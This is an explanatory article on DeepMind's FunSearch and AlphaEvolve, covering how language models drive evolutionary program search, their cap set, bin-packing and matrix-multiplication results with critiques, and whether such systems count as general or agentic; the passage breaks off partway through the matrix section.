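# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models inside evolutionary search, and what is general, capable and agentic in them

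## What are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and why do they raise a question about safety?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are systems from Google DeepMind that search for new mathematical objects and better algorithms by writing programs and testing them. In both, a language model writes a candidate program, and separate software runs and scores it. The system stores programs that score well and includes a few of them in its next request to the model as examples to improve on. After thousands or millions of rounds, the user takes the best program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented its successor, which can rewrite whole files of code, while FunSearch rewrote a single function.

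The language model is the proposer, the scoring code is the evaluator, and the store of programs is the program database. Novikov and colleagues give the search loop in six lines of pseudocode: draw a parent program and some others from the database, build a prompt from them, have the model generate a change, apply the change to the parent, run the evaluator on the result, and add the new program to the database with its scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve's work on mathematics, describes the model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the "fitness function" in a process that mimics natural selection. The user typically supplies the evaluator and so decides which programs count as fit.

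### Language models and their plausible errors

A large language model is, strictly, a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its output is a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary that this token comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Berlin". Multiplying such probabilities together, token by token, gives the probability of a whole text:

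p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Other software gets text out of the function by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the sequence and calling the model again. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes this step, called sampling. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different programs, which gives an evolutionary search the variety it needs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) stresses that the bare function is passive and does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chat application.

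FunSearch samples from a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) do not change during the search. The model therefore carries nothing over from one call to the next. The program database stores the search's progress, which reaches the model only as text in the prompt.

Text sampled from a good model reads well and is sometimes false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the right date is in autumn. They trace such errors to the statistics of training. Suppose that all plausible texts divide into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and that one uses the model's own probabilities to classify texts as valid or not. Kalai and colleagues prove that

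rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassified texts) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the misclassification rate refers to an even mix of valid texts and errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Birthdays follow no pattern that a classifier could learn, so misclassification is high. Each person also has 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes the second term small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small too. The errors that remain are a consequence of fitting the distribution of language, even if the training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so it pays to guess.

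A language model's wording also does not reliably show which of its answers are guesses. In the experiments reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (it scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Someone who wants new mathematics from a language model therefore needs a check that does not rely on what the model says about itself.

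In FunSearch the evaluator is that check. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes it as a guard against hallucinations and incorrect ideas. It works because the model's output is code that can be run. FunSearch discards a program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid result, and a program built on a mistaken idea will usually score badly and drop out of use. A bad candidate therefore mostly wastes a little computing time, whereas a false statement in a chat may mislead somebody. But any property that nobody wrote into the scoring code goes unchecked.

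### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

All this depends on being able to score proposed solutions. For example, a wedding might have 120 guests, tables of eight, and a list of people who must not sit together. Finding a seating plan that respects the whole list can take several evenings, and there may be no such plan, but checking a finished plan takes a few minutes. The checker can also count the clashes, use that count to rank two imperfect plans, and keep working on the better one.

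Many mathematical problems are like this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call them "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve", and give NP-complete optimisation problems as an example. A computer can evaluate a proposed solution to one of these problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but most researchers believe that no comparably fast method can find the best solution.

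FunSearch's best-known case is the cap set problem. It concerns lists of *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2, which are added entry by entry, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different ones sum to zero, and the task is to find the largest. With eight entries there are only 6,561 lists, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities to search at around 3 to the power 1,600. Checking a collection is trivial by comparison, because for each pair of lists exactly one list would complete a forbidden trio, and the computer only has to check whether the collection contains it. A collection of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs. FunSearch found a valid collection of 512, while the previous record was 496, according to *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024).

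A check of this kind proves that 512 is attainable, but it does not show whether 513 is. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has reviewed both systems, points out that proving an upper limit is much harder, because it requires showing that no larger set exists. The loop therefore suits problems where the goal is to find a better example. Novikov and colleagues also place tasks that require manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, since no program can score them.

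### From genetic programming to language models

People were evolving programs long before language models could write them, using a technique called genetic programming. It starts with poor programs, randomly changes them or swaps pieces between them, keeps the variants that do best on the task, and repeats. The rule for making the random changes is called the mutation operator, and researchers designed it by hand. A simple operator might replace one part of a program with a different part chosen at random.

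*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) identifies two obstacles that kept genetic programming from wider success. First, researchers often had to specify in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which limited what could evolve. Second, code is brittle. A small enough change to a weight in a neural network changes the network's behaviour only slightly, but a small random edit to a program often changes its behaviour drastically, so nearby variants give the search little guidance.

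To address this, Lehman and colleagues used a language model as the mutation operator. The model was trained on diffs, which are records of the changes programmers have made to files, each with a short message describing its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model outputs an edit that a programmer might plausibly have made. They compared it with random mutation on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in the function, first four misnamed variables and then a wrong divisor, and required a single mutation to repair them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could fix all five, with only 300 million parameters, which is very small by present standards.

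That test rather favours the language model, because programmers often fix misnamed variables and the model was trained on their fixes. The main experiment is stronger evidence. It used Sodarace, a simulation of two-dimensional walking robots that the model had not met in pretraining. Starting from one mediocre hand-written design, the loop generated hundreds of thousands of programs that build working walkers. Lehman and colleagues argue that neither conventional evolution nor the language model alone could have come close. They grant that older methods keep an advantage in principle when the desired programs are very unlike anything in the model's training data. They also trained the model on the programs the search produced, whereas FunSearch leaves its model unchanged.

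### Generality, capability and agency

To assess such a combination, we need to distinguish three properties that people conflate in everyday talk about "powerful AI". Generality is the breadth of tasks a component or system can handle without being rebuilt. Capability is how well it performs a given task. Agency is the degree to which it chooses actions to bring about outcomes.

The distinction between generality and capability has a precedent at DeepMind. *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Morris and colleagues for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, defines performance as depth on a given task and generality as breadth across tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces both definitions. The framework grades autonomy, which is closely related to agency, on a separate axis, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*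 (2026) explains.

A system can be general, capable or agentic without being all three. A small language model will respond to questions about cooking, tax law and Python but may answer all of them poorly, so it is general but not very capable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached superhuman strength at the game and can do nothing else, so its capability is narrow. A thermostat is agentic in a very modest way, because it senses the temperature and switches the furnace on or off to keep a room warm, but it has no generality.

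*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) makes such comparisons with scores from 0 to 5. It gives AlphaGo 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools 2 and 3, and a Waymo driverless car 4 and 2. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but they would have to change a lot before autonomy and generality rose and fell together. The paper treats generality as one ingredient of agency, along with autonomy, the power to affect an environment, and the complexity of the goals pursued. For a system made of several parts, it is more useful to treat generality and agency separately, because a part may be general without choosing anything.

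### A broad model in a narrow search

Some arguments about AI safety depend on whether these properties occur together. In the *Executive summary* of his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre argues that the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he recommends building "Tool AI" that avoids the combination. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he suggests that people could get much of the benefit from composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together under human supervision. No single component would come near artificial general intelligence, even if the whole system was general and highly capable. He adds that tools are not necessarily safe, giving the chainsaw as an example.

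FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are existing systems that are hard to classify because they combine a broad language model with a narrow search. The model proposes programs, and Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, describes such models as versatile enough to summarise documents, write code and brainstorm. Each search pursues whatever one evaluator measures, and Davis observes that FunSearch's prompt does not tell the model which problem it is working on. Yet the results can exceed what people had achieved. DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of Gemini, the model family it uses to propose programs, by 1%.

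The company's descriptions do not settle the matter. The announcement calls AlphaEvolve an "agent" for "general-purpose algorithm discovery", and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, still calls it a coding agent. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, written for customers, calls it a "specialized" agent. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, rejects both parts of the announcement's description. He finds the range of problems "remarkably narrow" and holds that AlphaEvolve is "in no sense an agent". He says the same of a desk calculator but counts a thermostat as an agent.

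Whether AlphaEvolve is an agent affects which safety concerns apply to it. If it is one, the usual concerns about machines that pursue goals apply, including that it will reach a goal in a way its users did not want. If it is closer to a calculator, the focus is more on the people who write the evaluator and what they do with the resulting programs. Both systems combine a language model with other components, so what is true of one part may not be true of another. For instance, the model in FunSearch learns nothing during a search, while the database around it fills with increasingly better programs.

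## How does FunSearch work, and what did it find?

To give FunSearch a problem, a user writes a short Python program that solves it, even if badly, and marks one function for the search to rewrite. In Romera-Paredes and colleagues' program for cap sets, `solve` builds a candidate set, `priority` determines the order in which `solve` tries possible members, and `evaluate` returns the score. FunSearch rewrites only `priority`. The rest of the program, called the skeleton, stays the same throughout the search.

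### One cycle of the search

The cap set skeleton is a greedy algorithm, which means it makes choices one at a time and never undoes them. It calls `priority` on every vector (a list of *n* entries) to get a number. It then goes through the vectors from the highest number to the lowest, adding each one to the set unless it would complete a forbidden trio with two already there. `evaluate` then counts the vectors in the set, and that count is the score.

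In two dimensions there are only nine vectors, from 00 to 22, so this can be followed by hand. The first version of `priority` returns 0 for all of them, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it adds 00 and then 01. It skips 02 because 00, 01 and 02 would break the rule by summing to zero in both positions (0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves no remainder when divided by 3). It then adds 10 and 11 and has to skip the other four. The result is {00, 01, 10, 11}, and no cap set in two dimensions is larger.

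In n dimensions, this starting program collects exactly the 2ⁿ vectors made up of 0s and 1s. In three dimensions that gives 8, while the best possible is 9. In eight dimensions it gives 256, half of what FunSearch eventually reached. A new version of `priority` can only change the order in which the skeleton considers the vectors, and the skeleton checks every addition, so a poor version produces a small cap set rather than an invalid one.

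To get a new version, FunSearch takes two old ones from the program database and sorts them by score. It renames the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`, and below them it writes the first line of a function that does not exist yet. Without the function bodies, the prompt looks like this:

```
def priority_v0(el, n):
    ...
def priority_v1(el, n):
    ...
def priority_v2(el, n):
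```

The model continues the text by writing a body for `priority_v2`. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. With two examples, the model can combine features of both, and they found that two worked better than one but that more than two helped little further.

The prompt omits the skeleton and the evaluator, but it can still name the problem. The published cap set file opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and the prompt-building procedure removes functions but leaves that comment in. Davis's remark that the model never learns which problem it is working on is therefore slightly too strong. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

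The researchers used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. They preferred a fast model to a better but slower one because a search needs about a million samples. Each prompt yields four completions, which go to the evaluators. An evaluator runs each program in a sandbox, which blocks internet access and stops programs that exceed their limits. For cap sets, these were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards programs that fail to run properly or return something invalid, as well as any that merely call one of the earlier versions in the prompt. The rest go into the database. Fifteen samplers and 140 evaluators work in parallel, so many cycles overlap.

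### Which programs return as examples

FunSearch groups programs into clusters by signature, which is the list of scores a program gets on the different test inputs. Suppose the evaluator tests each program in three and in four dimensions. A program that builds sets of 9 and 18 has the same average as one that builds sets of 8 and 19, but their signatures differ, so they belong to different clusters. Many programs in the same cluster probably do much the same thing. FunSearch draws a cluster first and then a program from it, rather than simply reusing its two best programs. A cluster of a thousand near-copies is therefore no more likely to be drawn than if it held a single program with the same scores.

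The chance of drawing cluster *i* depends on its score sᵢ, for example the average of its signature:

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), where T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N)

Here T is the temperature, *n* is the number of programs in the population so far, and T₀ and N are constants. A lower temperature makes the draw favour high scores more strongly. If three clusters have scores of 10, 11 and 12, then at T = 1 each extra point multiplies the chance of being drawn by about 2.7, and the three chances are about 9%, 24% and 67%. At T = 0.5, each point multiplies it by about 7.4, and the chances are about 2%, 12% and 87%. The temperature starts at T₀, falls to half that when *n* reaches N/2, and is close to zero just before *n* reaches N. It then jumps back to T₀ and declines again.

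Romera-Paredes and colleagues used T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000, which favor high scores much more strongly than the settings in this example. With their settings, the cluster with a score of 12 would be chosen over the other two more than 99.99% of the time, even at the start of a period. When scores are whole numbers, most of the variety must therefore come from other sources, such as the randomness of the model's sampling.

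Within a cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that conciseness helps to explain why the method can handle very large problems, since a few lines of code can generate a set of more than 200,000 vectors. They compare this loosely to a search for low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Davis objects that a brute-force program for finding the largest cap set would also be short, about 40 lines of Matlab, and would give the exact answer with enough time. So brevity alone doesn't make a program useful here, and the time limit also matters because it removes short programs that take too long to run.

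Finally, FunSearch divides its programs into ten islands, each of which starts with a copy of the user's program. For each prompt, it picks an island at random, takes both examples from it, and adds the new programs to the same island. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This helps with a common problem in evolutionary search, which is that a population can reach a point where almost every small change makes its best programs worse. If that happens on one island, the others continue, and the next reset may replace the stuck island's programs.

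Most of the improvement in a search comes early. Davis obtained figures for the best run on one task, which had a known maximum score of 3,003. The starting program scored 1,161 below the maximum. After 840 calls to the model the gap was 468, and after 88,548 calls it was 75. Closing it took 1,732,100 calls.

### A larger cap set in eight dimensions

Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, where the largest, called the Hill cap, has 112 vectors. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a larger cap set in the combined number of dimensions. Combining the Hill cap with the two-dimensional cap set of four vectors therefore gives 112 × 4 = 448 vectors in eight dimensions. More elaborate combinations had reached 496. Nobody had given FunSearch any method of combining smaller sets, and it found a program that builds a set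 of 512 vectors directly.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional search 140 times and found a set of size 512 in only four runs. At that rate, it would take about 80 runs to have a 90% chance of finding at least one such set. The low success rate does not weaken the mathematical result, since one valid set is enough, but it does mean that a single failed run is weak evidence that no larger set exists.

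Because FunSearch produces a program, the researchers could also study how the set was built. They noticed that the first 128 vectors the program added had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. In the code, a vector's priority depended heavily on whether entries at the same distance from the front and the back matched. The researchers used these patterns to write an explicit recipe for all 512 vectors, and found that it resembled the construction of the Hill cap.

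### The capacity bound and the symmetry

Mathematicians care more about how fast the size of the largest cap set grows with dimension than about its size in any one dimension. If cₙ is the largest size in *n* dimensions, the capacity C is the supremum of cₙ^(1/n), so cₙ grows roughly like Cⁿ. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C. The vectors of 0s and 1s give 2, and the Hill cap gives 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. FunSearch's set of 512, the result that attracted the most attention, gives only about 2.181, so it did not improve the lower bound.

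The record at the time was 2.2180, from Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), which raised the bound from 2.2174 after nearly two decades. Tyrrell's bound relied on admissible sets, which serve as instructions for combining small cap sets into very large ones. The vectors in an admissible set also have entries that are 0, 1 or 2. In the version FunSearch used, all of them have the same number *w* of nonzero entries, and no two have these in exactly the same positions. Any three of the vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one nonzero number. For example, the vectors 100, 010 and 001, with *w* = 1, satisfy this rule because their entries in the first position are 1, 0 and 0.

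An admissible set is full-size if it has a vector for every possible choice of nonzero positions. For vectors with 12 entries, 7 of them nonzero, a full-size set has 792 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the cap set skeleton with one for admissible sets and again evolved `priority`. Three of five runs found a full-size set, which raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

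People then read the code. The supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues explains that the program looped through the 12 positions but always handled them in the same groups. Positions 0, 4 and 8 formed one group, positions 1, 5 and 9 another, and so on. Rotating the three entries within a group left a vector's priority unchanged. The finished set might still not have had this symmetry, because the greedy algorithm skips some high-priority vectors, so the researchers checked the set and found that it did.

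They had also used FunSearch to make the program easier to interpret. They changed the score to the size of the set minus one millionth of a point for each vector left out despite having a higher priority than some vector in the set. This penalty was meant to favor priority functions that describe the set closely and don't depend on the skeleton to filter out their mistakes. The resulting function was longer than the original, but it showed the grouping more clearly.

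The researchers then guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for longer vectors and wrote a new skeleton that searches only for those. For vectors with 24 entries, the general skeleton would list 3²⁴ vectors, or about 282 billion. The symmetric skeleton describes each group of three entries with one of seven codes, which leaves 7⁸ combinations, or about 5.8 million. With the symmetric skeleton, FunSearch found a full-size set of 15-entry vectors, which it had failed to find without the symmetry, and the bound rose to about 2.2195. A set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries, about 69% of full size, raised it to 2.2202.

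More than four fifths of the total rise, 0.0018 out of 0.0022, therefore came after people had noticed the symmetry and rewritten the skeleton. Davis calls this exchange the most interesting aspect of the project. He attributes the observation to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and a leading expert on cap sets, and gives him "99.99% of the credit". That percentage is rhetorical, and it undervalues FunSearch's contribution, which was to supply an unusual example in a form people could read and use. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets with 12 entries have this symmetry, yet all three successful runs produced one that does.

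The rise was the largest in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound at the time, 2.756, which Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had proved. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) later had a language model write programs with adjustable parts, which an ordinary search algorithm then tuned. Their method, *X-evolve*, needed up to a hundred times fewer calls to the model than earlier leading methods. It matched the best known cap sets in three to eight dimensions and raised the capacity bound slightly, to 2.2203. Eric Naslund announced a construction that gave 2.22175. Then Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound of more than 2.2292 with a recursive construction that does not require the small building blocks to be cap sets themselves. Lu's bound exceeds FunSearch's by about four times as much as FunSearch's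 exceeded Tyrrell's.

### Online bin packing

FunSearch's other main result concerns bin packing, the practical problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each before seeing the next. Two simple rules are standard. First fit puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it in the fullest bin with enough room.

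Here the evolved function takes the size of an item and the free space in each bin, and scores each bin. The skeleton puts the item into the highest-scoring bin. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from best fit and evolved one rule for each of two kinds of data. The OR datasets come from a public library of test problems, with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins of 150. The Weibull datasets draw item sizes from a bell-like distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems. The figures below show the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a theoretical minimum, so lower is better.

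| Dataset | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The OR datasets range from 120 items per problem in OR1 to 1,000 in OR4. FunSearch trained only on 120-item problems, so its growing lead shows that the rule also works on larger problems of the same kind.

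The rule avoids leaving gaps that no item can fill. Suppose a bin has 70 units free and an item of 52 arrives. Best fit may put it there and leave 18 units, which are wasted because the smallest item is 20. The best evolved rule for the OR data uses a partly filled bin if at most 7 units would remain. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one.

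A rule adapted to one range of sizes may do badly on another. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets: three from FunSearch, two from a related system and five designed by people. Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's best OR rule came second, although it was not the sole winner on any dataset. Its Weibull rule came last, using on average 113.21% more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 5.85% for best fit. On new problems from the distribution it had evolved for, the Weibull rule won easily, with an excess of 0.69% against 4.14% for best fit at 5,000 items. Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules made little difference to their overall results.

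This is a demanding test for a rule evolved for one distribution and one bin capacity, but the table shows only that the rules generalise to more items, not to different kinds of items. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, a 2026 paper by mathematicians who used an open-source version of FunSearch, similarly reports that in their experience programs evolved on fixed instances tend not to do well on further ones. This hardly matters for cap sets, because the user wants one particular set and can check it, but in bin packing the user wants the program itself, and its value depends on how well it handles unseen problems.

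Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, question whether the task was hard. They found no earlier research on online packing with these distributions, and they suspect that nobody had considered the question important. They also reduced the evolved rules to a simple one with two thresholds: put the item in the tightest bin if the space left would be below the first threshold, and otherwise choose a bin where it would be above the second. With suitable thresholds, which took minutes to choose on a laptop, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's rule on the OR-type data and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull data. They also found that the evolved OR rule beats best fit only when there are many items, while best fit is better on average with fewer than about 90.

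Herrmann and Pallez also test the claim that the programs are interpretable. The OR rule was fairly easy to understand, but the Weibull rule was not. One of its lines subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. They had to watch the rule run to discover that it avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20 units, a number that appears nowhere in the code. Readable code helped people find the symmetry in the admissible sets, but it was little help in understanding the Weibull rule.

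Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that best fit could be beaten may have helped them find their simpler rule. The improvement over best fit is real, and FunSearch found it first, but Herrmann and Pallez's work undermines the suggestion that finding it required a deep idea.

### How much the results matter, and which problems suit the method

In January 2024, Davis judged FunSearch's results "moderately interesting mathematically", while stressing that he is not an expert in the area. He saw no clear case that they contributed much more to mathematics than the results of earlier computer systems, such as the theorem prover that settled the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996. The later work on the capacity bound suggests that the cap set results were at least worth improving on. The bin-packing rules have had less influence. Herrmann and Pallez found many papers that developed better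 search systems, but none that built on the rules.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report two further applications in combinatorics. In one, which concerns sending messages without error over a noisy channel, FunSearch found a set of 754 compatible codewords, beating the previous record of 748. Davis asks which other problems the team tried, since the paper mentions no failures. Without that information, we cannot tell from four successful applications how often the method works.

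Cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect from the number of model calls. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an admissible-set experiment with two million samples would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. For the experiments in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, calls to a commercial model cost about $10 in total.

The kind of problem is a tighter restriction. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best when a problem meets three conditions:

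- An efficient evaluator is available.
- The score shows how much better one attempt is than another, and is not just a pass or a fail.
- The user can supply a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve.

FunSearch needs a score detailed enough to guide its search. When the problem is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, the number satisfied is a useful score. Proving theorems is outside the method's scope because it is unclear how to score a partly successful proof in enough detail.

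Davis suspects that "works best" should read "works at all". He adds that some version of the evolved function must let the skeleton reach a good solution, and that users can rarely be sure of this in advance. He was surprised that the team chose such a simple greedy algorithm, which computes every priority at the start and ignores what is already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried programs that take the current set into account, but these gave no better results. AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole files, relaxes the third condition but still needs an evaluator that scores better attempts higher.

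## How does AlphaEvolve work, and how good are its mathematical results?

A FunSearch user must isolate one function for the search to rewrite. An AlphaEvolve user instead puts special comment lines around each block of code that may change, and one file can hold several blocks. The code inside the blocks is the starting solution, which must run but can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The code outside them forms the skeleton, as in FunSearch. `evaluate` may return several scores instead of one.

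Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems roughly as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerator chips |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Model | small; larger ones brought no benefit | among the strongest available; better ones help |
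| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, results, instructions, literature |
| Scores | one | one or several |

Davis calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected" and regards most of the other changes as ordinary engineering progress. He questions the row on languages, because FunSearch's model could already write more than 20 and he found no AlphaEvolve experiment in any language but Python. He missed at least one experiment, in which Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit a chip circuit written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.

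### From prompt to database

AlphaEvolve's prompts can be long. Besides earlier programs, a prompt can include their scores and output, written instructions, equations and whole research papers. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current version with 86.2%, and asks for a change to the current one. The model answers with a short explanation and a set of edits like this:

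```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
return optax.adam(learning_rate)
=======
return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

AlphaEvolve finds the upper text in the current program and replaces it with the lower text. This edit swaps one training method for a variant that discourages large weights. The model can make several edits in one answer, for example to add a setting in one place and the code that uses it in another. For very short programs, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block instead.

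AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions and context in its prompts alongside the programs. A model suggests them for future prompts, and AlphaEvolve keeps them in a second database. Users can also supply alternative wordings for parts of a prompt, and AlphaEvolve picks among them at random to make the answers more varied.

AlphaEvolve uses two models to generate proposals. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of them, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but stronger and occasionally suggests something better. Neither model's weights change during the search. Novikov and colleagues mention training future models on AlphaEvolve's results only as a possible next step.

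A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages, running harder tests only on programs that do well on easier ones. For example, if a full test takes ten hours, testing 1,000 programs takes 10,000 hours. A six-minute first test that rejects 900 of them would cut the total to 1,100 hours. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as a program's simplicity. These grades are less reliable than a coded evaluator's, and Novikov and colleagues say that they have not optimised AlphaEvolve for this kind of grading.

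When `evaluate` returns several scores, AlphaEvolve can improve them together. Novikov and colleagues found that this often gives better results even if the user cares about only one score. They suggest that programs which excel on different scores tend to work differently, so including them in a prompt gives the model more varied examples.

The program database also has to preserve variety. Its design draws on FunSearch's islands and on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by features other than the score, such as length and running time, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. A 30-line program that scores 80 can survive alongside a 200-line program that scores 90 because they belong in different cells. With a single ranking, the short program and any useful idea in it might soon be lost. Novikov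 and colleagues do not say which features AlphaEvolve uses or how it combines the grid with the islands.

### Programs that build and programs that search

FunSearch's cap set programs built the set directly. AlphaEvolve can evolve such programs too, but for most of its mathematical results it evolved programs that search for an object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, calls this "search mode". Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds.

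In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for objects, because a call to a language model costs far more than checking one arrangement of points or one graph. If every call yields a single object, an ordinary search program that makes millions of small random changes may well do better for the same money. In search mode, one call yields a program that can try millions of objects. The programs also specialise as the search goes on. Early ones make large gains from a poor starting point, and later ones fine-tune an object that is already good.

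The final object may therefore come from a chain of programs, none of which could produce it from scratch. People can rarely learn much from reading these programs. A program that builds the object directly tends to be shorter and clearer. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction programs suit highly symmetric objects, which have short descriptions, and that search programs suit irregular ones.

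Georgiev and colleagues also use a "generalizer mode", in which a program must solve a problem for every size *n* and the evaluator scores it on many sizes. This is harder, but a success gives mathematicians a pattern they may be able to prove. The mode worked better when the researchers showed AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small *n*.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

The result that Novikov and colleagues emphasise most concerns matrix multiplication, which graphics and machine learning rely on heavily. For two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, the top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The standard method uses two multiplications for each of the four entries, or eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. Two of his products are

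P = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and Q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

In P + Q the term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels, which leaves the top right entry. This alone saves no multiplications, but P and Q each also contribute to another entry, and such sharing removes one multiplication overall.

Methods of this type all have the same form. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B, and the method then adds the result, with further weights, to entries of the product C. For 4 × 4 matrices, number the entries of each matrix from 1 to 16, and let T be the three-dimensional table, or tensor, in which Tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if aᵢbⱼ is one of the terms of cₖ and 0 otherwise. The table has 4,096 positions, and 64 of them contain a 1. A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when

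Tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ uᵣ(i) × vᵣ(j) × wᵣ(k), for r = 1, …, R

at every position, where uᵣ, vᵣ and wᵣ are the weights of the r-th multiplication for A, B and C. Each term in the sum is a rank-one tensor, and the smallest possible R is the rank of T. The search for a method with fewer multiplications is therefore a search for a way to write T as a sum of fewer rank-one tensors.

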